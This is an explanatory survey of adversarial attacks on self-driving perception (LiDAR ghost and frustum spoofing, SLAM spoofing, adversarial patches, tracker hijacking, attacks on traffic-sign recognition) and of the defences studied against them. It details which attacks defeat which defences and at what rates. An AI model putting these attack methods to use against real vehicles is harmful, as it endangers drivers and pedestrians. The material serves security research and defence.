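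Xiao, Pan and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and optimised the false points to fool both the network and the detector. Against the PointPillars detector, this adaptive attack succeeded about 45 percent of the time without the defence and 13 to 22 percent with it, depending on the version. Against the other two detectors, it succeeded only about 9 and 13 percent of the time even without the defence, so the lower rates with the defence are weak evidence that it works. The researchers didn't adapt Sun and colleagues' attack because it involves no optimisation that they could modify.

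These checks can all remove a fake car, but none of them can recover a real one that an attacker has hidden. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) notes that researchers consider hiding a car more dangerous than adding a fake one because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

### Making the check delete a real car

The attacks that defeated CARLO needed no optimisation. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues rebuilt the defence because its code was unavailable. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), they report that CARLO made almost no difference when they placed the fake object 30 metres away instead of five to eight.

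The number of pulses that hit an object falls with the square of its distance, so a car that returns 2,000 points at 6 metres returns roughly 2,000 × (6/30)² = 80 at 30 metres. At that distance, a ghost of 60 points leaves only 20 pulses to pass through, and *g* drops from 0.97 to 0.25. An attacker can start the ghost far away and move it closer, so the victim vehicle's tracker has already accepted it by the time it is close enough for CARLO to reject.

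The defence itself creates the other weakness. If an attacker places false points behind a real car, CARLO treats them as pulses that passed through the car and deletes the detection. With 200 randomly placed points, this attack worked in more than 40 percent of attempts on cars 50 metres away.

### A false distance in the right direction

Combining LiDAR with a camera should expose a ghost in an empty lane, and Hallyburton and colleagues were the first to test this systematically. They ran the ordinary ghost attack on four detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data. On three of them, the attack generally succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. It succeeded more often on the fourth, but nearly 40 percent of that detector's detections were false even without an attack.

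The frustum attack keeps the camera and LiDAR in agreement. A single camera shows the direction of a car but doesn't measure its distance, so the car could be anywhere in a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that starts at the camera and widens through the car's outline in the image. The attacker places false LiDAR points inside this region, in front of a real car or behind it. The software combines these points with the car in the image because both are in the same direction.

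One camera-LiDAR detector finds cars in the image first, then uses the LiDAR points in each car's direction to work out its distance. In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 points, but 20 false points seven metres behind it made the detector report the car only at the false position.

Hallyburton and colleagues used KITTI recordings to simulate more than 75 million attacks against the four fusion detectors and three LiDAR-only detectors. For nearly every car 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of points produced a false car. This is the attacker's best case, since someone at the roadside couldn't try every combination first. But the attack didn't need much precision. The average minimum number of points needed was usually below 20, and a random cluster worked about as well as one shaped like a car.

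The frustum attack also got past the checks on LiDAR data:

| Defence | Success rate of an ordinary ghost 5 to 8 metres ahead | Share of successful frustum attacks that still worked with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 5.5% | 92–100% |
| Sequential view fusion | 2.3% | 90% |

CARLO fails here because the real car in front blocks most of the laser pulses that would otherwise pass through the space where the ghost appears.

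A few seconds of this can mislead the tracker. In one case study, the attacker injected a cluster ten times in two seconds behind a car waiting at a junction, each time closer to the victim. The tracker accepted eight of the resulting detections and predicted a collision in about one second. In another, five injections made a car ahead on the motorway appear to accelerate away, which could make the victim's cruise control speed up and close the real gap. Hallyburton and colleagues also ran Apollo on recorded simulator data with false points added, and it braked hard and stopped in its lane.

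The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers moved a cluster of false points back and forth behind a real car, but the LiDAR and the attacking device both stood still. The LiDAR also didn't use random firing times. However, random firing times scatter false points only along the beam, which keeps them inside the frustum, so a small amount of scatter might not help defend against the attack.

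### What agreement between sensors can prove

Agreement between two sensors confirms only what both of them measure. In the frustum attack, the camera and LiDAR both measure direction, but only the LiDAR measures distance. The camera image gives some evidence of distance, because a car 32 metres away should look 22 percent smaller than the same car at 25 metres. But a hatchback and an SUV can differ in height by about that much, so a size check on a single image would be weak. Radar measures distance independently, so a check against it would be harder to defeat unless the attacker could spoof the radar too.

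Camera and LiDAR data can also lead to the same wrong result when both sensors work perfectly. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed a solid object that a self-driving car's software fails to detect in either kind of data. An optimiser adjusts the object's surface in small steps, each chosen to make detection less likely. This requires calculating how a slight change in shape affects detection, which is difficult because LiDAR detectors often sort points into cells, and the number of points in a cell changes abruptly when one crosses the boundary. Cao and colleagues had to work around this for the LiDAR and the camera at the same time.

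Apollo's combined camera and LiDAR detection missed the object, and the attack also worked on other fusion algorithms. Cao and colleagues also 3D-printed the object and recorded it with real sensors. It satisfies every physical rule that CARLO checks because it is solid and blocks the laser. A LiDAR that authenticates its pulses would also accept the echoes, because they are real reflections of its own pulses. But the object's points are still in the point cloud, so a vehicle whose software treated any large cluster above the road as an obstacle might stop for the object without recognising it.

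This attack has practical limits. Hallyburton and colleagues point out that the attacker needs the victim's detection models or very similar ones. The attacker also has to leave the object on the road in advance. Xiao, Pan and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to target a particular car, and that people may find the object after the first accident. The first car to pass the object is still at risk.

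Disagreement between sensors is just as ambiguous. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes attacks in which mirrors make a LiDAR detect a phantom object or miss a real one. It proposes comparing the LiDAR's detections with those from cameras or radar, but warns against deleting every detection the camera doesn't confirm, because in poor light a camera can miss a real obstacle that the LiDAR detects clearly. A thermal camera could help at night, since a phantom gives off no heat, but a car that has been parked for hours gives off little. *MirrorGuard* (2026) instead removes the phantom points in software.

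How well fusion protects cars overall is largely unknown. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which researchers had tested against sensor fusion. The success rates of the other 55 are therefore weak evidence of how a car that combines its sensors would fare. Some of these attacks would probably fail, as the ordinary ghost did against three of the four fusion detectors. Others might need only a small change, such as moving the ghost behind a real car. The few attacks that researchers have tested under fusion are also a biased sample, because some were designed to defeat it.

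### Shifting the car's own position

A self-driving car also uses its LiDAR and a map to check its GPS position. Many robots have no detailed map, so they use SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which builds a map as the robot moves. The software lines up each new scan with earlier ones and uses the shift that gives the best fit to work out how far the robot has travelled.

Earlier spoofing attacks on SLAM worked mainly in places with few distinctive shapes, because the many real walls and corners in a street or building outweighed the false points. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made the attack work in streets and buildings too. Earlier attacks injected a curved wall at a fixed distance, which pulled the position estimate in several directions at once. The new attack injects a flat wall or a corner, so that the errors all point the same way, and moves it towards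 or away from the vehicle between scans. SLAM software ignores points that have jumped too far since the last scan, so the attack moves the false wall just slowly enough for the software to treat it as the same wall.

In simulations with 100 attacker positions on each of three routes, the older attack caused a position error of at least three metres in 23 percent of trials and the new one in 87 percent. Two of the three SLAM programs tested also use data from an IMU, so combining it with LiDAR data didn't prevent the attack. In an indoor experiment with real laser equipment, the attack succeeded close to 100 percent of the time against all three programs. That figure comes from processing the recorded data many times with different random settings, so it doesn't represent 100 separate physical attacks. The LiDAR was again an older model, and Nagata and colleagues expect random firing times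 to be an effective defence.

#### Comparing LiDAR with inertial sensors

For vehicles without such a LiDAR, the researchers propose ISD-SLAM. An earlier defence by Nagata's group needed the LiDAR's raw waveforms, which most commercial models don't provide. ISD-SLAM uses only an IMU or wheel sensors, which false laser points can't affect. It compares the movement according to SLAM with the movement according to these sensors, and combines the difference in direction and the difference in speed into one number:

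*D* = *w*(direction) × *E*(direction) + *w*(speed) × *E*(speed)

The two weights add up to 1. If *D* exceeds a threshold, the software discards the SLAM position and continues by dead reckoning. When the attack ends, the software restarts SLAM and joins the new track to the old one. It estimates the vehicle's movement between the alarm and the restart by assuming constant velocity. This assumption is a weak point, because a vehicle that braked at 2 metres per second squared for three seconds would end up nine metres from where the software placed it.

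In simulation, ISD-SLAM detected 97 percent of the attack-induced errors, and 96 percent of its alarms were correct. It also prevented the sharp jump in position error that the attack otherwise caused. The 96 percent figure depends on how common attacks were in the test. If half of the checks took place under attack, about 4 percent of normal checks would have raised a false alarm. At that rate, with ten checks a second, a vehicle that nobody was attacking would abandon its LiDAR position every two or three seconds.

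Nagata and colleagues set the weights and the threshold by automated search on simulated attacks, then tested them on different routes, where they worked well. But they found it hard to determine the best weights when the route is unknown, and they name this as an open problem. One likely reason is that the estimated direction of travel becomes unreliable at low speed. If the speed estimate has a sideways error of 0.1 metres per second, the direction is wrong by less than one degree at 10 metres per second but by 45 degrees at 0.1 metres per second. A large direction weight could therefore suit a motorway but cause constant false alarms in a car park. A small one would make it harder to detect an attack that turns the estimated path without changing the speed.

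The defence has been tested only against attacks designed without it in mind. An attacker who knew about it would try to replace the sudden jump with a slow drift. Nagata and colleagues cite a 0.29-metre error as enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road, which is a tenth of the error they counted as a successful attack. A false drift of 5 centimetres per second would reach 0.29 metres in about six seconds, and normal sensor errors could easily hide a difference in speed that small. It's unclear whether anyone could control the SLAM estimate that finely with a roadside laser.

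## Checking what a car's camera sees against how the world behaves

A patch on the back of a car can make a vision model label the car a pedestrian, but the car is still the size of a car and moves with the traffic. Some defences leave the vision model unchanged and check its output against the object's size and motion, much as CARLO checks a car reported by LiDAR against the laser pulses that pass through it.

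### A person who moves like a car

Driving software gives each object a label and a track, which is the sequence of boxes around the object in successive images. It normally works these out separately. Man, Muller and colleagues proposed checking whether they match in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023). Their system, PercepGuard, feeds the position, height and width of each box into a recurrent neural network, which processes one box at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier ones. The network is trained on ordinary driving videos to recognize the tracks of cars, pedestrians, bikes, buses and trucks. If it classifies a track as a car's but the vision model labels the object "person", the software raises an alarm. It needs about five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second.

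On BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos, PercepGuard raised a false alarm for 5 percent of objects. A car that tracked a hundred objects would get about five false alarms, too many to brake for every time. Man and colleagues then optimised patches to make the vision model mistake cars for people. The patches worked in 83 to 93 percent of cases, depending on their size, and PercepGuard detected more than 99 percent of the successful attacks.

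The adaptive attacker had full knowledge of both the vision model and PercepGuard. Each patch had to produce the label "person" and change the boxes, for instance from wide to tall, so that the track looked like a person's. With the largest patches, which would cover the back of most cars in the videos, PercepGuard's detection rate fell to 86 percent, and 12.6 percent of attacks achieved both goals.

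These attacks work because the boxes show only relative movement. When one car follows another at 50 kilometres an hour, the box around the car in front hardly moves, and neither does the box around a person standing in front of a parked car. The two cases differ in the speed of the car carrying the camera. Man and colleagues added this speed and the object's relative speed to the network's inputs, then repeated the adaptive attack in the Carla driving simulator. The detection rate was 99 percent when the attacker controlled only the camera, 85 percent when the attacker also falsified the car's speed sensor, and 73 percent when the LiDAR was falsified as well.

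For the road tests, the researchers mounted a monitor on the back of a vehicle or projected patterns onto it from the car behind. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed the other two, in which both vehicles were moving at about 3 kilometres an hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. It detected every adaptive attack, but this was an easy test because the 40-inch monitor could display only the smallest patch size, and adaptive attacks of that size had succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on recorded videos.

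### Combining size, texture, behaviour and interactions

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, use more kinds of evidence and also suggest the correct label. A neural network first turns each object's box in the image into a 3D box. From the box's centre *c* in three successive frames, the software calculates the acceleration

*a* = *f*² × (*c*ₜ − 2*c*ₜ₋₁ + *c*ₜ₋₂)

where *f* is the number of frames per second. It then collects four kinds of evidence:

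- **Size.** The software looks up how common the object's length, width and height are in each class and applies Bayes' rule. A pedestrian is never four metres long.
- **Texture.** It samples eight small regions of the object and counts patterns of lighter and darker neighbouring pixels. Metal and cloth produce different counts, and a small patch affects only some of the regions.
- **Behaviour.** A recurrent network classifies the object's recent movement, for example as a vehicle turning left. Yu and colleagues labelled 13,857 examples to train it. Fixed rules then exclude any behaviour that contradicts the measured motion.
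- **Interaction.** Two objects count as interacting if they are about to reach the same point at nearly the same time, or are close enough to risk a collision. Further rules identify the relationship, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist.

A conditional random field combines this evidence. It is a graph with a node for each object and an edge for each interaction, and it gives every possible set of labels a score:

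*E* = Σ (size + texture + *w*₁ × behaviour) + Σ *w*₂

The first sum runs over the objects. Its terms are the probabilities that each object's size, texture and behaviour fit its proposed label. The weight *w*₁ is learned for that label's behaviours. The second sum runs over the interactions, and *w*₂ is a learned weight for each pair of labels. The software chooses the set of labels with the highest score, so the label of one car can affect the label of the car it is following.

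The table shows a simplified example with invented numbers. A patched car is driving at 50 kilometres an hour, another car is following it, and the vision model has labelled the patched car "pedestrian".

| Evidence | Score for "car" | Score for "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|
| Size: 4.5 metres long | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Texture: partly covered by the patch | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour: steady speed along the lane | 0.90 | 0.10 |
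| Interaction: the car behind keeps its distance | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Total | 3.05 | 0.95 |

PhySense would therefore reject "pedestrian" and suggest "car". If the patch made the texture evidence point entirely to a pedestrian, "car" would still win by 2.65 to 1.35. If the attacker also fully controlled the behaviour evidence, "pedestrian" would win by 2.25 to 1.75.

A second graph connects each object to its earlier appearances, based on the distance and overlap between the 3D boxes. If an object's earlier label matches the vision model's current one, the software keeps that label without further calculation. When the patch changes the car's label, the labels differ, so the software weighs the evidence again.

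#### Fitting the check into the driving loop

In the initial version, the steps took about 70 milliseconds per frame in total, more than half of it for texture. Yu and colleagues spread the work over several processor cores. They set the number of parallel tasks from the number of objects in the previous frame, since this rarely changes much between frames. They also let each stage start on a new frame while the next stage is still working on the previous one. The stages take about the same time, so none holds up the others.

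The average running time fell to 37 milliseconds on a server with a high-end processor and graphics card. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about a metre in that time. In the simulator, running PhySense changed the car's path by less than 3 centimetres on average in each direction.

#### Tests on recordings and on the road

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense against three published attacks, two using patches and one using a projector, on the nuScenes and KITTI datasets and on videos from Carla. It detected more than 99 percent of the wrong labels and corrected at least 98 percent. The false-alarm rate was about 5 percent on nuScenes and Carla and zero on KITTI. Most of the errors were confusions between cars and trucks, which should rarely matter because a self-driving car would usually react to both the same way.

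In the same tests, PercepGuard detected 96 percent of the attacks but had a false-alarm rate of 23 percent, far above the 5 percent in its own study. Yu and colleagues attribute the higher rate partly to the network's bias towards vehicles, which it acquired in training.

The researchers also recorded 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3, including encounters with vehicles that carried printed patches, screens or projected patterns. The screens and projectors often failed in daylight, so the researchers tested them at night and in garages. They ran PhySense on the recordings, so these were not end-to-end tests. PhySense ran in 39 milliseconds and was slightly less accurate than on the datasets because passing objects sometimes blocked the view.

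#### Trying to satisfy several cues together

The adaptive attacker knew how PhySense worked and could observe its output. Yu and colleagues tried three strategies:

- Patches that targeted the texture and behaviour evidence as well as the vision model got past PhySense at least once in 12 percent of cases.
- Patches optimised on the combined output of PhySense and the vision model did so in 7 percent of cases.
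- No patch managed to plant a wrong label in earlier frames for the software to carry forward.

Many patches fooled both systems, but seldom into giving the same wrong label over several frames.

The low success rates may partly reflect a weak search. Some parts of PhySense have no gradient to show which change to a patch would help the attack, so Yu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which varies many candidates and keeps the best. They acknowledge that the second strategy could do better with more computing time. They didn't try the technique from *Obfuscated Gradients* for approximating missing gradients.

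The attack on individual cues also left out size, which may be the most important cue. When Yu and colleagues removed size from PhySense, the share of correct labels fell from 98 to 70 percent, while removing any other cue left it at 83 percent or more. A neural network estimates size from the same camera image, so a patch might distort that estimate too.

### Points that should stay where they are

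Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, use the camera image to check the outputs of other sensors as well, including the car's position and the obstacles that its software reports. PhyScout picks out keypoints, small details such as corners that are easy to find again in the next frame, and triangulates their 3D positions. It then predicts where each point should appear if the car's reported state is correct. A point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead has the horizontal image position

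*u* = *f* × *X* / *Z* + *c*

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels and *c* is the centre of the image. The residual is therefore a distance in the image, measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a false shift of 0.2 metres in the car's position moves the predicted image of a lamp post 20 metres ahead by 10 pixels. For a building 100 metres away, the difference is only 2 pixels.

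PhyScout looks for several kinds of conflict:

- The car's reported position jumps, but the image changes smoothly.
- The reported position drifts, and the predicted points no longer line up with the image.
- An obstacle appears, but the points inside its box don't fit its reported distance.
- An obstacle disappears or changes from a car to a bird, but its points stay where they should be.

The last check relies on a change, so it might miss an object that the vision model had mislabelled from the start.

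In tests with Apollo and Carla, PhyScout detected every type of attack within 55 to 75 milliseconds, using about 8 percent of the processor's capacity and no graphics card. Apollo took 208 milliseconds to turn a false reading into a control command, which leaves time to block the command. But Xu and colleagues produced the attacks by changing messages inside Apollo, and they set the alarm thresholds to cover all the attack scenarios they tried. The drift was also fast, at 0.2 metres per frame, so the test doesn't show whether PhyScout would detect the slow drifts that get past many residual detectors.

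The only physical test used a small robot that drove indoors towards a stop sign at one metre per second. In twenty trials with normal and patched signs, PhyScout detected all the attacks in about 80 milliseconds and raised no false alarms. So few trials in such a simple setting give little evidence of how often PhyScout would raise false alarms on a road.

Xu and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on single images from KITTI. In the first, they had to move more than 62 percent of the keypoints by 15 pixels to disrupt the position estimate. In the second, they placed patches at random and used approximate gradients to maximize the residual, but the average residual stayed below 5, compared with thresholds of 10 or higher in the simulator tests.

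Neither attack tried to hide a false position, which would require making the residual smaller. Hiding a car from PhyScout might also be easier than these results suggest, because the attacker would need to disturb only the points on that car, and a patch on its back could cover many of them. PhyScout's threat model excludes patches that cover the whole target.

### Attacks that leave the label correct

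Tracker hijacking changes where an object seems to be without changing what kind of object it appears to be. A tracker drops an object only after missing it in several frames. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack that only hides a car from the object detector would have to work in at least 98 percent of 60 consecutive frames to affect the driving much.

Their own attack needs only about three frames. A patch on the back of a car makes the detector report the car's bounding box slightly to the side of its true position. The tracker matches this shifted box to the car's existing track and gives the track a sideways velocity. By the time the detector finds the real car again, the track has moved too far away to match it. The false track continues for a while, and the tracker needs several more frames to confirm the real car as a new object. A parked car can therefore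 seem to move into the victim's lane, or a car ahead can seem to leave it.

On recorded drives, 98.1 percent of the attacks separated the car from its track. An earlier digital attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded at most a quarter of the time in the same comparison. A printed patch 74 centimetres wide on a real car succeeded 77.5 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues then fed the false tracks into Apollo in a simulator, where 81.3 percent of runs ended in a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop. The attacker needed full knowledge of the object detector but not of the tracker.

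The attack leaves most of the cues in this section intact. The label "car" is correct, the box keeps roughly the same shape, and the patch covers only part of the car's texture. Changing lanes is also normal behaviour for a car. Man and colleagues suggest that PercepGuard could detect hijacking, because an attacker would find it hard to keep the false track consistent, but they didn't test this. Yu and colleagues didn't test PhySense on it either. The points on the real car stay in place while the box moves away, which might give PhyScout useful evidence, but Xu and colleagues tested it only on obstacles that appeared, disappeared or changed class.

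Wang (2024), in *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, repeated the physical tests of the ControlLoc attack in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The defences in that evaluation were five image filters, so it didn't test whether checking the camera's view against how the world behaves would stop the attack.

A limit on acceleration might be a better check. Suppose the false box of a car 1.8 metres wide shifts sideways by 0.6 metres between frames. The old and new boxes still share half of their combined area, which is enough for many trackers to match them. At ten frames a second, the car would appear to go from no sideways movement to 6 metres per second in a tenth of a second, an acceleration of about six times gravity. PhySense calculates acceleration, but uses it only to classify objects. An attacker could respond with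 smaller shifts, but the patch would then have to control the box for longer.

### Filtering the image or retraining the model

Other defences try to stop the vision model from making the error. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several of them on finding stop signs with the object detector YOLOv8 and on estimating the distance to the car ahead with the model from OpenPilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance system.

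The table shows the average error in distance under Auto-PGD, an attack that improves its pattern over many steps. A positive error means the model overestimates the distance to the car, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

| Defence | Error when the car is within 20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Extra time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m | None |
| Blurring the image | 25.6 m | 2.2 m | About 20 ms |
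| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 m | −21.3 m | About 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on four attacks | 5.8 m | 1.5 m | None |
| Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model | 5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1–2 seconds |

Adversarial training, or training the model on attacked images, looks best here because it adds no delay and works at both distances. But when the images contained only random noise, which had barely affected the original model, the retrained model underestimated distances of 60 to 80 metres by an average of 43 metres. With that error, a car 70 metres ahead would seem 27 metres away, which could cause needless braking.

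Training on one attack can also make a model more vulnerable to another. Under a simple one-step attack, YOLOv8's detection score for stop signs fell from 73 percent with no defence to 41 percent after training on images with optimised patches. Chen and colleagues tested the retrained models on stored images instead of designing new attacks against each one, so an adaptive attacker might do considerably better.

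Filtering or retraining could still complement the consistency checks. The attack on OpenPilot, for example, changes the reported distance to a car but not its label, so PercepGuard and PhySense might not detect it. PhyScout compares an obstacle's reported distance with the points in the image, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it on this attack. Yu and colleagues recommend combining PhySense with an efficient way of cleaning the image. Finding one may be difficult, because a diffusion-based method in their comparison restored the correct label in only about a quarter of cases.

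## Traffic-sign recognition in cars on sale

Many ordinary cars read road signs with a camera and show the speed limit or a stop sign on the dashboard. Researchers have designed checks to catch errors in camera vision, but the protection in these cars comes from a feature that manufacturers apparently built for the driver's convenience.

The two main kinds of attack on sign recognition are hiding attacks, which put a pattern on a real sign so that the vision model misses it, and appearing attacks, which make the model detect a sign that isn't there. Researchers had mostly tried both on academic models. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful attack on a commercial system, though a result from one system is little evidence about others.

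Ningfei Wang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), tried three published hiding attacks, called RP2, SIB and FTE, on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. An attacker can't normally see inside a car's software, so the researchers optimised each pattern against a stand-in model they had access to, then checked whether it also worked on the car. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, which made five functions to test. With three attacks and two stand-in models per attack, there were 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each sign three times on the roof of a parking structure.

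The cars displayed every clean sign. Only two of the 30 combinations hid a sign, and both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three attempts. The success rate was therefore 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers, which had mostly transferred the attacks between academic models. The original rates were also poor predictors of which attack would work. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8 percent, and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in this test. RP2, with a reported rate of 18.9 percent, accounted for one of the two successes.

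With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 63 percent of the time would still fail every run in about one test out of 20. But 28 combinations failed in all 84 of their runs, so few of them can be that effective. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They added up the sales of whole brands, so the estimate assumes that different models from one brand behave alike.

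### Signs that stay in memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds and took the sign away. They waited 20 to 60 seconds, then drove past the place where the sign had been. An object tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it. Three of the four cars retained the sign in every trial, even after a one-second view and a 60-second wait.

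The researchers call this spatial memorisation. The car stores the sign with its location and keeps it until the car passes that location, however long that takes. A stop sign stays on the display until the car has passed it, while a speed limit appears when the car reaches the sign, where the new limit begins.

Manufacturers' manuals describe similar behaviour as part of how the display works. According to Mazda's *Traffic Sign Display Indication*, a speed limit appears once the camera has recognised the sign and the car has passed it. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System* describes an icon that stays on for a set time and distance.

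Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major reason for the attacks' low success rate. It can't be the only reason, because the car without spatial memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that two attacks fooled had spatial memory. The cars' vision models probably also differ from the academic ones in ways that keep many patterns from transferring.

### Why memory works against hiding and in favour of false signs

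Suppose a car's camera records 30 frames of a sign as the car approaches, and the car stores the sign if it recognizes it in any one of them. An attack that hides the sign in 95 percent of frames, each independently of the others, hides it in all 30 frames 0.95³⁰ = 21 percent of the time. If the car recognizes a false sign in 5 percent of frames, likewise independently, it stores that sign 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79 percent of the time.

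Errors in successive frames aren't always independent. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, contrasts errors in steady rain, which can be independent of each other, with errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which recur because the surface is still there in the next frame. A patch on a sign also stays there from frame to frame. In simulated tests of driving models that combine vision and language, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) found that patches caused failures lasting 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row.

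The table shows how much this could matter. The middle row applies if the frames come in blocks of six and every frame in a block has the same outcome.

| How the 30 frames behave | Real sign stays hidden throughout | False sign registers at least once |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 21% | 79% |
| Five blocks of six | 77% | 23% |
| All the same | 95% | 5% |

Remembering detected signs makes less difference, both to attacks that hide a sign and to attacks that show a false one, when the camera frames are alike. It makes more difference as the car approaches, because the sign grows from a few pixels to a large shape and a pattern that works at 25 metres may fail at eight. If an attack always hides the sign in the first 29 of 30 frames and always fails in the last, its average success rate per frame is 97 percent, but the car detects the sign every time. A false sign needs to work at only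 one distance, because the car then remembers it.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested false signs on two commercial systems. The patterns resemble logos or street art, and only 21 percent of people surveyed took one for a real sign. The cars displayed a false speed limit or a false warning of children crossing in 97 percent of runs. The researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory between runs so that one success could not carry over to the next run. Memory may have contributed little to the 97 percent rate, since the speed-limit pattern already fooled the researchers' own detector in about 98 percent of daylight frames.

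A manufacturer could make false signs less likely to work by requiring the car to recognize a sign several times before storing it. If the car had to recognize the sign in at least three of 30 independent frames, the false sign in the example would succeed 19 percent of the time instead of 79. But the hiding attack would then succeed 81 percent of the time instead of 21, because the car would have to recognize the hidden sign three times instead of once.

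Because the car remembers a sign once it has recognised it, a further defence against hidden signs can also fail in most frames and still be useful. If an image filter restored a hidden sign in only 10 percent of independent frames, the car would recognise the sign at least once in 96 percent of approaches. To protect against a false sign, the same filter would have to work in every frame.

### Success measures that include memory

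Earlier papers usually averaged an attack's success over frames or distances. Wang and colleagues propose two measures that estimate what a car that memorises signs would display. They divide the car's approach to a sign into segments lasting *t*, the shortest time in which the car can memorise a sign. There are *m* = *d* / (*vt*) segments, where *d* is the distance at which the model normally starts to detect the sign and *v* is the car's speed.

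If *h*ⱼ is the share of frames in segment *j* in which the attack hides the sign, and *a*ⱼ is the share in which a false sign registers, the measures are

SysHA = *h*₁ × *h*₂ × … × *h*ₘ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × … × (1 − *a*ₘ)

SysHA measures the success of hiding attacks, and SysAA measures the success of appearing attacks. If an attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, the old average success rate is 50 percent for either kind. The new metrics account for memory, so the hiding attack scores zero and the appearing attack scores 100 percent.

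The scores depend heavily on *t*, which outsiders don't know. For example, a car travelling at 12 metres per second that can detect a sign from 30 metres has 2.5 seconds to do so. If an attack hides the sign in 90 percent of frames throughout, SysHA is 59 percent when *t* is half a second (five segments) and 7 percent when *t* is a tenth of a second (25 segments). The experiment with the parked cars showed only that a one-second view is enough, so Wang and colleagues average over 20 values of *t* up to one second. The formulas also treat the segments as independent, but they may not be when the same patch stays on the sign.

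The new measures reverse one earlier comparison. The paper that introduced SIB contained both a hiding and an appearing attack:

| SIB attack on stop-sign recognition | Average over frames | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, attacker knows the model | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Hiding, transferred to other models | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Appearing, attacker knows the model | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Appearing, transferred to other models | 31.7% | 64.2% |

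When memory is taken into account, faking a sign is easier than hiding one, whether or not the attacker knows the model. The old average, which leaves memory out, makes hiding look easier. The success rates of the other two hiding attacks, RP2 and FTE, fell to 6.6 percent or less even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

The SIB paper also introduced a nested pattern to make false signs work over a wider range of distances. When Wang and colleagues added it to an RP2 false sign, the average over frames rose from 68 to 83 percent. The score with memory rose only from 98 to 100 percent, so an attacker would gain almost nothing from adding the pattern.

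For hiding attacks transferred to unfamiliar models, SysHA averaged 12.6 percent, which Wang and colleagues consider consistent with their tests on cars. The match is loose. They calculated SysHA for stop signs, and on the cars the attacks worked in two of the 12 stop-sign combinations and none of the 18 speed-limit combinations. Six of the stop-sign combinations were on the car without spatial memory, and the SysHA formula doesn't apply to that car.

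### From a missed sign to a missed stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether missed detections lead to missed stops, using five combinations of a published attack and a detector. They printed the attacked signs, filmed them beside a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often the detector found each sign at each distance. They then ran driving software in a simulator and randomly dropped detections at the measured rates. The software had only an ordinary tracker, which soon discards a sign.

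The simulated car stopped in time in every run at 40, 48 and 56 kilometres an hour, although the most successful attack hid the sign 71 percent of the time on average. That average covers nine distance ranges. In the five ranges beyond 20 metres, the detector never found the sign even without an attack, but its misses still counted as successes for the attack.

An attack succeeds only if the tracker does not have the sign when the car must start braking. At 48 kilometres an hour, the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. One attack hid the sign in 53 percent of frames overall, but the detector found it in 90 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. Failures closer to the sign came too late to prevent the car from stopping.

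The simulation may have been too favourable to the car because it dropped detections at random, which breaks up the long runs of misses that cause a tracker to drop an object. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found in simulated car-following that the length of gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did.

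The result also depended on how hard the car braked. At 56 kilometres an hour, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop, and one that brakes at 3.4 needs about 36. FTE hid the sign in at least 96 percent of frames beyond 30 metres, which is where the second car must start braking. With the two trackers that drop a sign soonest after it is no longer detected, the violation rates were zero under hard braking, and 20 and 50 percent under gentle braking.

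Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where detection still affects braking. This raised violations from zero to around 70 percent of runs on average, but the attacks required full knowledge of the detector. Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs, since an existing pattern printed on a T-shirt led to collisions in about 47 percent of simulated runs without any redesign.

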